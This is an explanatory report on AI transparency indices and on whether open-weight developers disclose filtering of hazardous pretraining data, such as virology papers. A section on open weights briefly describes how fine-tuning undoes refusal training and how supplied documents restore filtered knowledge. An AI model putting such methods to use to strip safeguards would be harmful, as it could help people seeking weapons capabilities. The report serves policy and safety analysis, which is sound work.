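# Transparency scores for open-weight developers' training data, and what they say about hazard filtering

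## What is being scored, and who scores it

A transparency score measures how much an AI developer has told the public about a model and how it was built. Outside bodies produce these scores by checking the developer's disclosures against a fixed list of questions. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index), which researchers at Stanford and other universities published in 2023, 2024 and 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, that people adapt to many uses. The Index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and a developer earns one point for each disclosure that meets the written criteria. Each edition scores a developer on only its flagship model.

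Some of the indicators concern where the training text came from, how much of it there was, and what the developer did to it before training. Besides how open the developer was, a reader may want to learn from these indicators whether it removed dangerous material, such as text that would help someone make a biological weapon, before training the model.

### From the web to the training set

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive phase, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, called the pretraining data. Later phases, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests.

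Developers usually build a training set in four steps: they collect text, mostly from the web, remove duplicates, filter out what they do not want, and mix the rest in chosen proportions. The order of the middle two steps varies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the count at each stage for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory. For these models, AI2 filtered the text before removing duplicates.

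The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A blocklist removed spam and adult sites, and simple rules removed pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols or not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Deleting exact copies reduced this to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies and repeated passages reduced it to 9.7 billion. Software sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. To choose the proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different blends to see which blend gave the best test results. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and included roughly one in eighty of the original web documents. About three quarters of the tokens came from web pages, and most of the rest came from scientific PDFs and computer code.

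In an account like this one, "filtering" mostly means quality control. AI2 discarded 84.6 percent of its web documents at the filtering stage, but a developer can truthfully report a figure like that without having looked for dangerous documents. If anything, the mixing step worked against removing hazardous material, because the best-performing blend gave science and technology a much larger share than they have on the web.

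### Why the weights do not give the data away

Anyone can inspect a model's released weights, but they cannot work out most of the training text from them.

The narrowest version of the task is membership inference, which means deciding whether a given model trained on a given document. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They took OLMo 2 1B, a small AI2 model with a public training recipe, and repeated one stage of its training after adding one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 matched pairs. Existing methods that used only the resulting model scored within 0.07 of chance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also had a twin model, unavailable to any outsider, that differed only in not having trained on the added documents. Even with it, their main test identified only 3.8 percent of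 the added documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others.

Training on a collection of documents is easier to detect than training on a single document. With the twin for comparison, thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect training on a set of documents four times out of five. With a model retrained from the public recipe, it took fourteen. But retraining requires a public recipe and its data, and a developer that releases only its finished weights provides neither. The experiment covers one small model and one stage of training, and most documents appeared only once in training. Repeated documents are easier to detect, but developers delete duplicates partly to prevent repetition.

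Coarser facts about the training data can be estimated from the weights. *WARP* (2026) describes a method for estimating what share of the data came from each broad domain, with average errors of about 5 percentage points on BERT and 10 on GPT-2 Small, both tiny models by present standards. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a related method, which selects documents from a public corpus so that fine-tuning on them (a short further round of training) produces a model close to the released one. These documents are a workable substitute for the original fine-tuning data, but they don't show whether it included a few thousand particular papers. That leaves outsiders with two sources of evidence: the developer's disclosures and tests of the finished model's knowledge.

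### Open weights, open data and disclosure

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its training data may or may not be public, and for Meta's Llama 4 it is not. A fully open model, such as Ai2's Olmo 3, also comes with its training data and training code. Ai2's later *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, announces five small models together with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

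Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

The Index scores transparency, meaning public access to information about a model. Openness is public access to the model itself, including its weights. People use the two words interchangeably, but a developer can be strong on one and weak on the other. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by members of the Index team, puts Meta at 31 out of 100 for the 2025 edition, even though Meta releases its weights. Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4. Writer, which sells access to its model over the internet and keeps the weights private, finished among the top three.

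IBM releases weights and scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history. Stanford HAI credits it as the only company that described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it and that gave external parties such as auditors access to the data. This access is more limited than making the data available for public download.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows the five open-weight developers scoring higher on average than the eight closed developers in every part of the Index. But IBM and AI21 Labs raise the open-weight average considerably. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, and those two, along with Meta, probably have the best-known open-weight models.

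### Two kinds of filtering

A web crawl might contain a forum thread where people trade racial abuse and sexual threats. It might also contain a sober, properly referenced virology paper on the mutations that allow an influenza virus to spread through the air between mammals.

Harmful-content filtering removes hate speech, sexual material and abuse from training data. Hazard filtering removes text that teaches dangerous capabilities, above all the making of biological or chemical weapons. A harmful-content filter would remove an abusive thread but keep a paper that teaches such capabilities, provided the paper contains nothing offensive. A hazard filter would do the reverse. A developer can run either filter without the other.

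The distinction is hard to keep because developers' terms don't reflect it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering pretraining data "for harmful content", but the steps it lists are removing duplicates, sexually explicit and similar material, and personal information. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same phrase for both child sexual abuse material and bioweapon protocols. A developer's statement that it filtered for harmful content therefore doesn't show which kinds of material it removed.

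Hazard filters and toxicity filters also seem to affect models differently. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had removed text related to dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. The models lacked that knowledge and were slow to acquire it when the researchers tried to train it back in. In earlier experiments, models trained on data with toxic text removed and then given safety training were sometimes easier to talk into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that the results differ because toxicity is a propensity, while dual-use biology depends on knowledge. In their account, a model can learn to be abusive from almost any text because abuse requires no precise facts, whereas technical facts appear in a small number of documents that can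 be removed. If they are right, a good result from a toxicity filter is poor evidence of how well a hazard filter will work.

### Why open weights raise the stakes

A company that runs its model on its own servers can try to stop misuse by screening prompts and responses, closing accounts, or patching or withdrawing the model. It gives up nearly all of these options if it publishes the weights, because other people then run the model on their own machines, where no one may be monitoring its use, and the company cannot recall the copies.

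The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights. The usual one is training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, and a user can easily undo the refusals by fine-tuning on suitable examples. O'Brien and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that such attacks consistently defeat existing safeguards within several hundred training steps, often fewer.

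Hazard filtering acts earlier, before the model acquires any such knowledge. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for filtering on the grounds that a user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. The biology-filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the best alternatives the researchers tested.

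A determined user with the right documents can still give a filtered model the knowledge it lacks, either by training it further or by pasting the information into the conversation. The filtered models did use information supplied in conversation. Researchers also do not know precisely which documents give rise to which abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering appears to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Even so, filtering is one of the few measures a developer can take before publishing weights that still has an effect after they are downloaded, so it is worth asking whether the developer took it.

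### Which developers have scores

The Index covers only companies, and not all of them. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), scored ten developers. One entry was BLOOMZ, an open-weight model from BigScience, a large research collaboration. BigScience is not a company, so Bommasani and colleagues listed the model under Hugging Face, the company that hosted the project, to have an organisation they could follow over time. BLOOMZ has not appeared in any later edition.

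Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 developers and scored 13 for the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They again excluded non-profit and academic developers, reasoning that their practices naturally differ from those of profit-seeking companies. This excludes AI2, which the Index has never scored. The gap is awkward for anyone interested in training data, because AI2 publishes the data itself.

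| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes (Llama 2) | Yes | Yes (Llama 4) |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes (Mistral Medium 3) |
| IBM | No | Yes | Yes (Granite 3.3) |
| BigScience | Yes (BLOOMZ, under Hugging Face) | No | No |
| AI2 | No | No | No |

Mistral is known for releasing weights, but its 2025 flagship, Mistral Medium 3, was available only through the company's paid interface. The resulting score of 18 therefore measures disclosure about a closed model and is weak evidence of what Mistral discloses about the models users can download. Mistral also submitted no report that year, so the Index team compiled one from public sources.

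Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere declined to take part in the Index in 2025, and Stability AI, which it had scored in 2023, did not reply. These developers therefore have no score for 2025, rather than a low one. For AI2 and other developers outside the Index, readers have to use openness ratings, which record whether weights, data and code are available.

Even when a developer has a transparency score, its disclosures may include little about hazard filtering. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed leading developers' public statements about filtering harmful material out of pretraining data. Several developers mentioned doing it, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how they had removed it, how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result. A purchaser or regulator using one of these scores therefore has to work out how much they can learn from it about the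 model's training data, and whether any of that shows that the virology paper and others like it were removed.

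## How a disclosure becomes a score

For each edition of the Index, the researchers write the indicators, choose the developers and models, gather each developer's disclosures, score them, let the developer object, and publish the results. The 2025 edition took a year. Every step involves choices that change the result, sometimes by more than the gap between neighbouring companies in the ranking.

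### Writing the indicators

Each indicator has a name, a one-sentence definition and notes on what a developer must disclose to earn the point. Bommasani and colleagues drew up the original 100 indicators from research papers and public debate about AI and older technologies such as social media. For 2025, Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the list, had outside researchers review it, and added an example of a passing disclosure to each indicator.

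Bommasani and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no question leaves a scorer less room for opinion than a scale would, and that narrow questions overlap less. But yes-or-no scores don't distinguish a developer that barely meets a criterion from one that publishes everything, or one that just misses it from one that publishes nothing. In 2023 the team usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed to deserve half a point.

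All points count equally, so the team sets a topic's weight in the score by choosing how many indicators to give it. The 2023 list had two indicators on outsiders' access to the training data and seven on the people who label and produce data.

The 2025 index has stricter criteria for some indicators. A developer could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other questions are easier to answer. For example, developers are asked for the five largest data sources of each type instead of every source. Companies are more likely to answer that, but a few thousand virology papers would be too small a source to make the top five by volume.

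### Choosing developers and models

In 2023 the team looked for influential companies that differed from one another and that it could follow for years. Of the 23 companies it contacted for 2025, seven agreed to submit reports, half as many as in 2024. Among those that declined, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer and another said it was too busy. The team then added six companies that it considered too important to leave out, including DeepSeek and Alibaba as the leading Chinese developers and Mistral as the European one.

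The team picked each company's flagship model in 2023. In 2025, participating companies chose their own flagship in consultation with the team, weighing the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. Scoring one model keeps the work manageable and stops a company from collecting points for its best disclosures across several products. But a company's openness can vary between models. Bommasani and colleagues cite OpenAI, which released the weights of its speech model Whisper and many details of how it worked, but withheld both for GPT-4.

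The 2025 edition covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Someone who downloads a later release from Meta or IBM has to check whether the disclosures behind the score apply to that release.

### Gathering the evidence

The team has gathered its evidence differently in each edition.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who compiled the evidence | The Index team, from public documents | The companies | Seven companies; the team for the other six |
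| Could a company add facts it had never published? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement between scorers | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

For the first edition, the researchers searched for documents that the developers had made public by 15 September 2023. Anyone could repeat this search, and it treats every company equally, but a searcher can miss information.

In 2024 the team asked each company for a report addressing all 100 indicators, which the team would then publish. Companies released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and this information accounted for roughly half of the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. But the method depends on companies being willing to prepare the reports, and by 2025 many were not.

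The 2025 scores therefore come from a mix of reports. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations, the main one being that a company can include unpublished facts, such as an organisation chart, that no outside search would find. The pattern across the Index supports this. On 59 percent of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points, compared with 17 percent of the indicators about the model and 22 percent of those about its use.

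The other explanation is that companies unwilling to write a report are less forthcoming in general. To check, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as weights or a change log, which the team would find no matter who wrote the report. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that wrote no report do seem to disclose less, but they trail by about a quarter on these indicators, compared with more than half on the whole Index. The reporting method therefore probably accounts for much of the gap on the whole Index.

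IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also widen the gap between the averages. All three wrote their own reports, and without them the average for companies that did so falls to 36.5. Anthropic, whose report the team wrote, scored 46, which is higher than Amazon, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Among the open-weight developers, Meta scored one point lower than DeepSeek, even though Meta wrote its own report and DeepSeek did not.

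For the six team-written reports, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched in parallel with the researchers. It could make up to ten web queries per indicator, only on the company's own sites. The researchers compared its findings with theirs and kept whatever was relevant from either. For each company, the agent missed information the researchers had found for an average of 8 indicators and found additional information for an average of 13.

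The agent was least useful for the part of the Index that covers training data. It added information on at most one upstream indicator per company, and at one company it missed information on eight. Wan and colleagues think this is because facts about training data tend to be deep inside a few long documents, while facts about usage policies are scattered over many web pages. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so people had to check everything it found, and they assigned all the published scores. Newer agents would probably handle long documents better. One of the six companies was Anthropic itself, which is another reason to have people check the results.

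### From a sentence to a point

Data size is the simplest training-data indicator. To earn the point under the 2023 notes, a developer had to state how much data it used, in a suitable unit such as tokens or bytes, to at least one significant figure. It had to give separate figures for text, images and other types of data, but did not have to break them down by training phase.

For the 2024 edition, which used the same notes, AI21 Labs disclosed "a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens". This meets every condition because it has a unit and two significant figures, and the model handled only text. In 2025 AI21 Labs got no point because it gave no figure for its newer model, while Meta got the point by giving one for Llama 4. A developer earns the point by making the number public and doesn't have to name any source of the text.

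For each indicator, a scorer records a zero or a one and writes a short justification that relates the evidence to the criteria. The justification matters because developers can earn the same point for very different practices.

### Points for doing nothing

One of the 2023 indicators covers the steps a developer takes to deal with personal information in its training data. A developer could earn the point by describing how it removed names and addresses, but under the notes it could also earn it by reporting that it took no such steps. The notes on filtering out harmful data have the same provision, so a developer that reported doing no filtering would get that point. A developer that reported giving its data workers no labour protections would also get the point on that indicator.

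Bommasani and colleagues defend the principle with an example about wages. A developer that discloses paying data workers one cent an hour gets the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour but doesn't disclose it gets none. This is right, given that the Index measures transparency. A plain statement that a developer filtered nothing is more useful to a buyer than a paragraph about its commitment to safety.

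When the points are added up, a developer gets the same credit for admitting it lacks a practice as for having it. For example, a developer could earn the point for harmful-data filtering in the 2023 or 2024 edition without doing any filtering, and only the justification for the point shows whether it did.

The first edition was even more generous. Bommasani and colleagues write that they gave developers points for explicitly saying they do not share the information in question, and they list this among the ways a company could game the Index. A refusal seems to have counted for less in 2025. Google submitted a long explanation of why it withholds the amount of computing power it used for training, citing trade secrets and the risk of reverse engineering, but the point went only to IBM and Writer.

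Since 2025, a developer can also earn a point by disclosing that it does not have the information and naming the party that does. The rule is fair to a small company that rents its computers and cannot know how much electricity they used, but it makes some high scores hard to interpret. Writer earned every point for disclosing usage data, and IBM earned four out of five, yet both told the team that they lack information about how their business customers use the models. The companies probably earned some of those points by clearly explaining what they don't know.

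### How far two scorers agree

Two members of the team separately score every indicator for every company, then discuss their disagreements until they settle on a single answer. In 2025 the scorers agreed on 89.4 percent of 1,300 judgements, which left 138 disagreements. In 2023 they agreed on 85.2 percent of 1,000. Bommasani and colleagues attribute most of those disagreements to one scorer overlooking something or to different readings of an indicator's wording.

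Raw agreement flatters the scorers a little. When most answers are no, two people guessing independently would often match. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the scorers agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Bommasani and colleagues report 0.67 for 2023, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement. Wan and colleagues give only the raw percentage of agreement for 2025. If both scorers initially awarded about 35 percent of the points, chance agreement would be about 55 percent and kappa would be about 0.77.

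The improvement may come from tighter criteria and from the example disclosures, which companies imitated. Almost every disclosure IBM submitted follows the format of the team's example. This makes a report easier to score, but it also suggests how a company with enough staff can write its disclosures to score well.

For each company, two scorers settled about eleven indicators through discussion. Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta all scored between 31 and 41, so their order within that range deserves little weight. Scorers can also agree on a wrong score, because both will give a zero if the search misses the relevant document.

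### The company's reply

After the first round of scoring, the team sends each company its results and invites corrections. In 2023 the companies had two working weeks to respond and could cite only information already public by the September cut-off. All ten replied. Eight contested specific scores, about nine each, and gained an average of 1.25 points.

By 2025 this stage mattered much more. Companies had a week to give a first response, and many followed it with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 of its final 66 points this way.

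That average probably does not cover all thirteen companies. Scores change by whole points, and no whole number divided by thirteen gives 9.71, but 68 divided by seven does. Seven companies wrote their own reports, so the average may cover only them. Those companies had two chances to add information. The other six, whose reports the team wrote, had one chance, and most made little use of it. Wan and colleagues name Anthropic and DeepSeek as having engaged at this stage.

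The exchange catches mistakes and gets companies to publish things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. But a score also depends partly on how many hours a company's staff put into the exchange. Wan and colleagues say that companies that engage more score considerably higher.

### Publication and the scorers' own ties

The team publishes the companies' reports alongside the scores. For 2023 it also released all 1,000 scores with their sources and justifications. For anyone relying on a score, these records are a better starting point than the summaries, which contain errors. One passage of the 2025 paper gives Meta 28 and Anthropic 43, while others give 31 and 46. Only the higher pair is consistent with the published average of 40.69.

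The authors also declare their links to the industry. Percy Liang, a senior member of the team, co-founded the company Together AI and consulted for Microsoft until May 2023. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. The authors say that the scores were final by then and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

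The Stanford centres that house the Index have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. Wan and colleagues state that these partnerships did not affect the results. Readers can check this for themselves by comparing IBM's report with the criteria line by line.

### The EleutherAI critique

Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron did check, and in October 2023 they published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that develops open models. They had a stake in the matter because each had worked on BLOOMZ, the BigScience model in the index's first edition, or belonged to an institution that had.

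The critics' main objection is that the Index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Many of the 2023 indicators are written for developers that run a service with customers, such as those on whether users can appeal a suspension or which market sectors use the model. BigScience put the BLOOMZ weights online for anyone to download, so it had no accounts to suspend and no way to count users. The critics found more than ten indicators that could not apply to BLOOMZ but still lowered its score. GPT-4 received half the available points for training methods and for basic facts about the model, although in the critics' view OpenAI had revealed nothing of substance about how it built GPT-4. By their count, releasing the weights and the training data was worth 3 points out of 100.

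The critics also found factual errors. The Index team had marked BLOOMZ as not disclosing who owned the computers used for training, but the BLOOMZ paper gives this information. The team had also marked down the model's data documentation, although its main page links to extensive documentation. The critics rescored BLOOMZ at 85 percent, more than 30 points above its score in the Index.

That gap mixes two kinds of dispute. A missed paper is a mistake the team can correct. Whether a research project should lose points for having no appeals process depends on what the Index is for, and the critics' 85 partly reflects their answer. They also believe that BLOOMZ's licence already covered at least seven of the points it lost. The errors they list are still troubling because companies' feedback before publication had not caught them, and Hugging Face, which the Index treated as the developer,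 was one of the eight companies that contested scores. Two members of the Index team had contributed to BigScience, so hostility to the project probably doesn't explain the errors.

The Index replied in correspondence that the critics quote. On weights, it said that a developer that releases them scores on six separate indicators. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are private, had earned five of the six. On user data, the Index said that a developer would get the points if it disclosed that it does not store or sell any. The same rule about disclosing an absence works badly here, because BigScience finished its work in May 2022, more than a year before the Index existed, and could hardly have known which practices it would need to deny.

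Wan and colleagues do not cite the critique in the 2025 paper, but they thank Lambert for reviewing the new indicators, and several of the critique's complaints no longer apply. One was about a question on government inquiries, which has been removed. Another was about energy-use questions that a company renting its computers cannot answer, which the new allowance covers. Companies that write their own reports can now point the scorers to the right document. Scorers can still miss documents from other companies, as the AI agent's extra finds show.

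The larger objections still apply. Only four indicators in the 2025 list directly concern releasing the weights, releasing the training code, giving outsiders access to the data, or describing the data well enough for someone to rebuild it, while 36 cover how people use the model and how the company manages that use, including indicators on its largest enterprise customers and its government contracts. The critics also asked for error bars showing disagreement between scorers, but the 2025 scores have none.

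The Index now describes itself as a measure of AI companies and leaves out non-profit and academic developers. For IBM or Meta, which sell products or run services, that largely answers the complaint about commercial bias, but it doesn't help with BigScience or AI2. Anyone scoring a release from either of those two would need to set aside the indicators that cannot apply, or use only the upstream domain, and could not fairly compare the total with IBM's 95.

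## Picking out the points that concern data and filtering

A developer's total out of 100 is a poor guide to what it disclosed about its training data, because most of the points concern other things. Readers who care mainly about the data need to count only the indicators that concern it. In the 2023 edition, this changes which developer comes first.

### Ten data indicators in 2023 and 2024

Llama 2 came top of the first edition with 54 points, and BLOOMZ came second with 53. Ten of that year's 32 upstream indicators formed a group called Data, which covered matters such as the data's size, sources and licences. BLOOMZ earned 6 points in this group and Llama 2 earned 4, which Bommasani and colleagues report as 60 and 40 percent. BLOOMZ also led across the whole upstream domain, by 21 points to 14. Llama 2 earned more points outside that domain, notably on risks and mitigations, where BLOOMZ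 scored nothing.

Of the other eight models, the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 earned 4 data points, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Cohere's Command earned 2 each, and the remaining four earned none. No developer scored on who created the data, its copyright status or its licence status. BLOOMZ earned six of the other seven points. The EleutherAI critics complained that the scorers overlooked some of BLOOMZ's data documentation, so its score may be too low.

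The 2024 edition kept the same 100 indicators, so a data-only score for that year is a count of the same ten. The published reports make this count possible by listing every indicator separately. For example, Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) lists 2.5 trillion tokens under data size, awards the point, and records that IBM had already made the figure public. The count is useful because a higher total in 2024 did not necessarily come from the data indicators. Wan and colleagues write that the new information companies released that year was concentrated in human labour, computing power and usage policies.

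### Twenty data indicators in 2025

The 2025 list has 34 upstream indicators, of which 20 concern data. Twelve cover how the developer acquired the data, three cover how it processed the data, and five cover properties of the resulting data, such as its size and mix of languages.

The summary table in the 2025 paper gives percentages for acquisition and properties but leaves out processing. Converted to points, the percentages come to 17 out of 17 for IBM, 11 for AI21 Labs, 5 for Meta, 3 each for Alibaba and DeepSeek, and 0 for Mistral. The three processing points, which matter most for filtering, are only in the separate company reports.

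| Developer and model | Acquisition (of 12) | Processing (of 3) | Properties (of 5) | All data (of 20) | Whole Index (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 95 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 66 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 32 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 31 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 26 |
| Mistral, Mistral Medium 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

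The five open-weight developers rank in almost the same order on data as on the whole Index, but the gaps between them are different. IBM and AI21 Labs earned 33 of the five's 46 points on data. The other three each disclosed a quarter or less of what the Index covers on data. The differences among those three mean little, because scorers initially disagreed on about one judgement in ten across the 2025 Index. If the rate is similar for data, that is about two of the twenty data indicators for each company.

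The tie between Meta and DeepSeek is also misleading, because they share only one of their five points, the one for data size. Meta's other four are for its general methods of acquiring data, the name of its web crawler, its use of Facebook and Instagram posts, and the notice it gives the people who wrote them. DeepSeek's other four are for the sources and purposes of its synthetic data (text written by a model) and for two of the three processing indicators. Of the two developers, only DeepSeek earned points for information that would help a reader interested in filtering.

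The data indicators have to be counted separately because the published upstream score also covers other subjects. In 2025, 14 of the 34 upstream indicators concern computing power, training methods, cost and the company's organisation chart. DeepSeek earned at least six of those, for facts such as how many chips it used and for how long, which is more than it earned for data. Its upstream score therefore mostly reflects how openly it described its hardware and training stages.

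### How many of the twenty concern the text itself

Even the data-only score includes a good deal that is irrelevant to whether a virology paper was in the training set. Several indicators exist because of disputes over copyright, privacy and the treatment of data workers. They cover how a website can opt out of crawling, whether a supplier was paid, and what instructions annotators received.

IBM's perfect score of 20 includes five points for stating that it didn't use certain kinds of data. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company states that it trained on no customer data and commissioned no new human-written data. The first statement earned two points and the second earned three, including the point for labour practices.

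On a fairly generous reading, eight of the twenty indicators concern the text a model was trained on. They cover public datasets, licensed sources, three aspects of processing, the mix of subjects, outside access to the data, and replicability. IBM earned all eight points, AI21 Labs three and DeepSeek two. Meta, Alibaba and Mistral earned none, so all five of Meta's points came from the other twelve indicators.

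Those eight points also require less than you would expect from their names. A developer earns the one for subject mix by reporting the share of each main domain to one significant figure. IBM put education and science at 7 percent, health at 6 percent and technology at 4 percent. If the training data included 5,000 virology papers of 10,000 tokens each, they would make up 50 million of the 12 trillion tokens IBM reports, or about four parts in a million, and no breakdown by subject would reveal whether they were there. IBM's percentages are also based on document counts from before it chose the final proportions. That last step can greatly increase the share of science, as it did in the Olmo 3 pipeline.

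The licensed-sources indicator has a similar limit. IBM named four suppliers, including IEEE (the engineers' professional association) and OntoChem IT Solutions. OntoChem's name suggests chemistry, but developers only have to name their suppliers, not describe what they bought.

Replicability sounds like the strongest of the eight points. A developer earns it by listing all the training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, and where to get it. Data it developed internally is exempt. IBM passed by pointing to nine pages of a technical paper that link to the public datasets, and it acknowledges that some of the datasets it curated itself are not available. An outsider could therefore download the public part and search it for hazardous papers, but could not rebuild the whole training set. That search is probably the most useful thing IBM's score of 95 offers a reader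 concerned about hazards. However, the paper describes Granite 3.0 and the Index scored Granite 3.3, so the reader would first have to confirm that the list still applies.

To earn the point for outside access, a developer must give at least one financially independent party direct access to the data. IBM named two organisations, but one is its subsidiary Red Hat, so the point depends on the other, Schellman. Schellman audited IBM for certification under ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, and an auditor in that role has no particular reason to look for virology papers.

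### The old indicator for harmful data

Only one indicator in the history of the Index, "Harmful data filtration", has specifically covered filtering out harmful material. It was one of the ten Data indicators and appeared in both the 2023 and 2024 lists. To earn the point, a developer had to describe its filter or report that it had none.

Of the ten models scored in 2023, only Llama 2, BLOOMZ, GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion 2 earned this point. It made up half of GPT-4's data score. All three models with downloadable weights earned it, compared with one of the seven closed models. This fits the general pattern that year of open developers disclosing more about how they built their models.

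The result therefore doesn't show that four developers filtered their data and six didn't. A company that scored zero may have filtered thoroughly without disclosing it.

The point also did not show whether a developer had filtered out hazardous material. A developer could earn it by describing only a filter for pornography, because that counted as a filter for harmful content. The two indicators in the neighbouring group, Data Mitigations, covered privacy and copyright.

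### What replaced it in 2025

No indicator with that name or that subject survives in the 2025 list. Wan and colleagues explain that they merged indicators from the old Data and Data Mitigations groups into a new group, Data Processing, and added one on how the developer carries out each method. The new group has three indicators:

- Methods: what the developer does to turn the data it acquired into the data it trains on. The notes require "all of the methods" that substantively change the content.
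- Purpose: the main reason for each method.
- Techniques: how the developer implements each method, for example with a particular classifier or a list of known files.

All three concern processing in general. A developer whose only processing steps were deleting duplicates and removing non-English pages could earn all three points by describing those steps properly, without mentioning harmful content. Under the old indicator, it would have had to say that it didn't filter for harm. A processing point from 2025 is therefore less informative about whether a developer addressed harmful data than the filtration point it replaced.

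The written answers behind the points have become more useful, though. To get full marks, a developer now has to list its steps, give reasons and name its tools, and the Index publishes the answers. Someone investigating filtering can learn more by reading three detailed answers than from one point.

The examples that accompany the indicators show what kind of filtering the Index team had in mind. The sample answer for methods lists six steps, and the only one that concerns safety is removing images of child sexual abuse. The examples of purposes include removing toxic, personal or copyrighted data. One sample technique is matching files against the database of the NCMEC, the American centre that tracks images of abused children. None of the examples concerns weapons, pathogens or dangerous chemistry.

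### What the developers disclosed

The table below shows how the six developers did on the three processing indicators, and what kinds of unwanted content their answers mention.

| Developer | Methods | Purpose | Techniques | Content mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pirated or malicious sites; hate, abuse and profanity; malware |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 1 | 0 | "Toxic data"; personal and copyrighted data |
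| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 0 | Hate speech, pornography, violence, spam, infringement; personal data |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 0 | "Safety" labels, with no definition |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

#### IBM

Only IBM's answer is detailed enough to trace a document, such as the influenza paper, through the eight steps it lists.

The first step removes computer code with restrictive licences, which doesn't affect the paper. The second discards anything from a list of websites "known to share pirated or harmful content". IBM says this step is meant to remove data it suspects is pirated or malicious, so "harmful" may mean little more than sites that spread computer viruses. A journal's website is unlikely to be on the list. Steps three to five extract the text, keep twelve languages including English, and delete duplicates, which leaves one copy of the paper.

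The sixth step, which IBM calls HAP (hate, abuse and profanity) and malware filtering, is the one that sounds like a safety filter. IBM removes documents that classifiers flag for this content, but a sober scientific paper contains none of it. The seventh step removes low-quality text, using rules for things like too many bullet points and a score based on a small collection of documents known to be good. A well-edited journal article should do well here. The eighth step applies only to instruction data, the question-and-answer examples that developers use to teach a model to follow requests.

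So the paper most likely ends up in the training set. This developer scored three out of three for processing and twenty out of twenty for data.

IBM's answer is also uneven in detail. IBM discloses that it removes documents in which more than 30 percent of the lines end in an ellipsis, but it doesn't disclose the confidence threshold for discarding a document with the HAP classifier, or how much was discarded this way. The Index didn't require either figure.

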